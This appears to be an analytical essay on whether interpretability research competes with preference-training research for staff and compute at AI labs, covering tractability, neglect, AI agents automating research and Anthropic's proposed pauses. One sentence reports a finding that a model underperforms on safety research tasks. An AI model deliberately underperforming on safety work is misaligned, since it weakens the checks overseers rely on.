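Reverse-engineering may take much less effort than Google DeepMind assumed when it turned away from it, if a newer claim discussed in Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* holds up. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claims that large networks are much easier to read than most researchers believed. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron activity patterns he counted had one main job. Some people at OpenAI were ecstatic, while several interpretability researchers were merely pleased. Mowshowitz calls the work important but doubts that it will soon solve interpretability.

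*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete on tasks with black-box methods that don't require it. As a result, only work that beats those methods survives, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. This is a reasonable worry about basic research, but a company deciding how to catch faults next month is right to compare interpretability with methods that take less work.

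A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement objected to this way of choosing projects, pointing out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true, and they suggest funding some research that nobody expects to pay off soon, but they don't establish how much.

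Other critics say that researchers choose interpretability because it is tractable. Projects are easy to define, experiments give quick feedback, and the skills help people get well-paid machine-learning jobs. Problems that matter more may get less attention because newcomers wouldn't know where to start. This is a plausible account of why the field grew, and it makes that growth weaker evidence that the work is valuable.

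Still, tractability is a good reason to choose a project if the result matters. A project with a 50% chance of producing something worth 10 points is worth 5 points on average, while one with a 2% chance of producing something worth 100 points is worth 2. The critics are right only if researchers ignore a difference in importance large enough to outweigh the difference in the chance of success. Career incentives also work in both directions. Someone who learns to work with models through interpretability may later leave checking for a job in training.

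One argument for working on checks is that companies will fund preference training anyway, because they need it to sell a useful assistant. A safety researcher who joins that effort may only do what an employee would have done a few months later, and might add more by working on a check that companies don't need for their products. On this view, interpretability can be the better choice for one more safety researcher even if preference training is more important overall.

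The usual reply is that companies fund only the parts of preference training that improve their products. They may have little reason to reduce a reward model's errors to extremely low levels, or to look for subtle preferences that customers don't notice, so research on those problems could be as neglected as interpretability. The reply is right about particular projects, so a funder should ask whether a company would do a given project anyway, not whether it counts as training or checking. Neglect is also a weaker argument for interpretability than it was, because Anthropic now says it needs interpretability methods for its everyday safety work.

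### If agents do the research

AI agents could make the shortage of people less important. Suppose a project on either training or checking takes 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 processor-hours. An organisation with 1,000 researcher-hours and 20,000 processor-hours can do ten projects before it runs out of researchers' time. If agents cut the researchers' time to 10 hours per project but raise the compute to 1,500 processor-hours, the organisation has enough researchers' time for 100 projects but enough compute for only 13. Training and checking research would then compete for processors instead of people.

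This shift may have begun. *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress in capabilities nearly doubled in a year, and that much of the increase came from Anthropic's use of its own models. Anthropic withheld most of the material behind the estimate as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, notes that the amended share-offering document says Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

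AI agents may not help checking and training research equally. They work best when a program can score their attempts, and much of training has such scores, including reward model ratings and benchmark results. Proofs are even better suited to agents, because Lean can automatically reject a wrong one. Mowshowitz reports that Google DeepMind has formally proved important security properties of the messaging app Signal, though this result too is about software rather than a trained model.

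Interpretability is harder to automate because researchers often can't tell whether an explanation is right. An agent can produce 1,000 descriptions of a model's features overnight, but if people need ten minutes to check each one, they will need about 167 hours. Careful human judgment is then the scarce resource. Mowshowitz also mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which would fit this explanation but could have other causes.

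Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that using AI to speed up research could make capabilities advance faster than the company's ability to develop and validate safety measures, a risk factor quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

Rules about how companies use new models could favour checking. Amodei has proposed a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to speed up work on its next flagship models. According to ixbt.com, the company could still use the model for checks during the pause. Anthropic has so far committed only to an experiment with a two-week delay. Andrew Yoon of CivAI considers both too weak to prevent a sharp acceleration. Even two weeks could help an interpretability team if it got the processors as well as the model.

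### What would displacement look like?

Showing that checking displaces training research requires an estimate of what would have happened without the checking. Suppose a company adds ten interpretability researchers, and its preference-training team would otherwise have grown from 40 to 50. If that team grows only to 44, the new hires displaced six people, even though both teams got larger. If it still reaches 50, they displaced nobody. To tell whether displacement occurred, outsiders would need the company's hiring plans as well as its headcounts.

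The most useful record of competition for compute would be a list of requests that the company refused or delayed, with the work that got the processors instead. An interpretability team that waits three weeks for a preference-training run to finish has lost computing time to training. If a product launch delays both, they are competing with the product for compute. Philanthropic funders could publish the applications they ranked just below the cutoff, which would show what an interpretability grant replaced.

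Anthropic could use its reassignment of more than 100 people to measure whether checking and training research compete for staff. It could record how many went to interpretability, how many of those had worked on preference training, and which training projects slowed down after they left. METR's employees at Anthropic might already be able to see much of this information.
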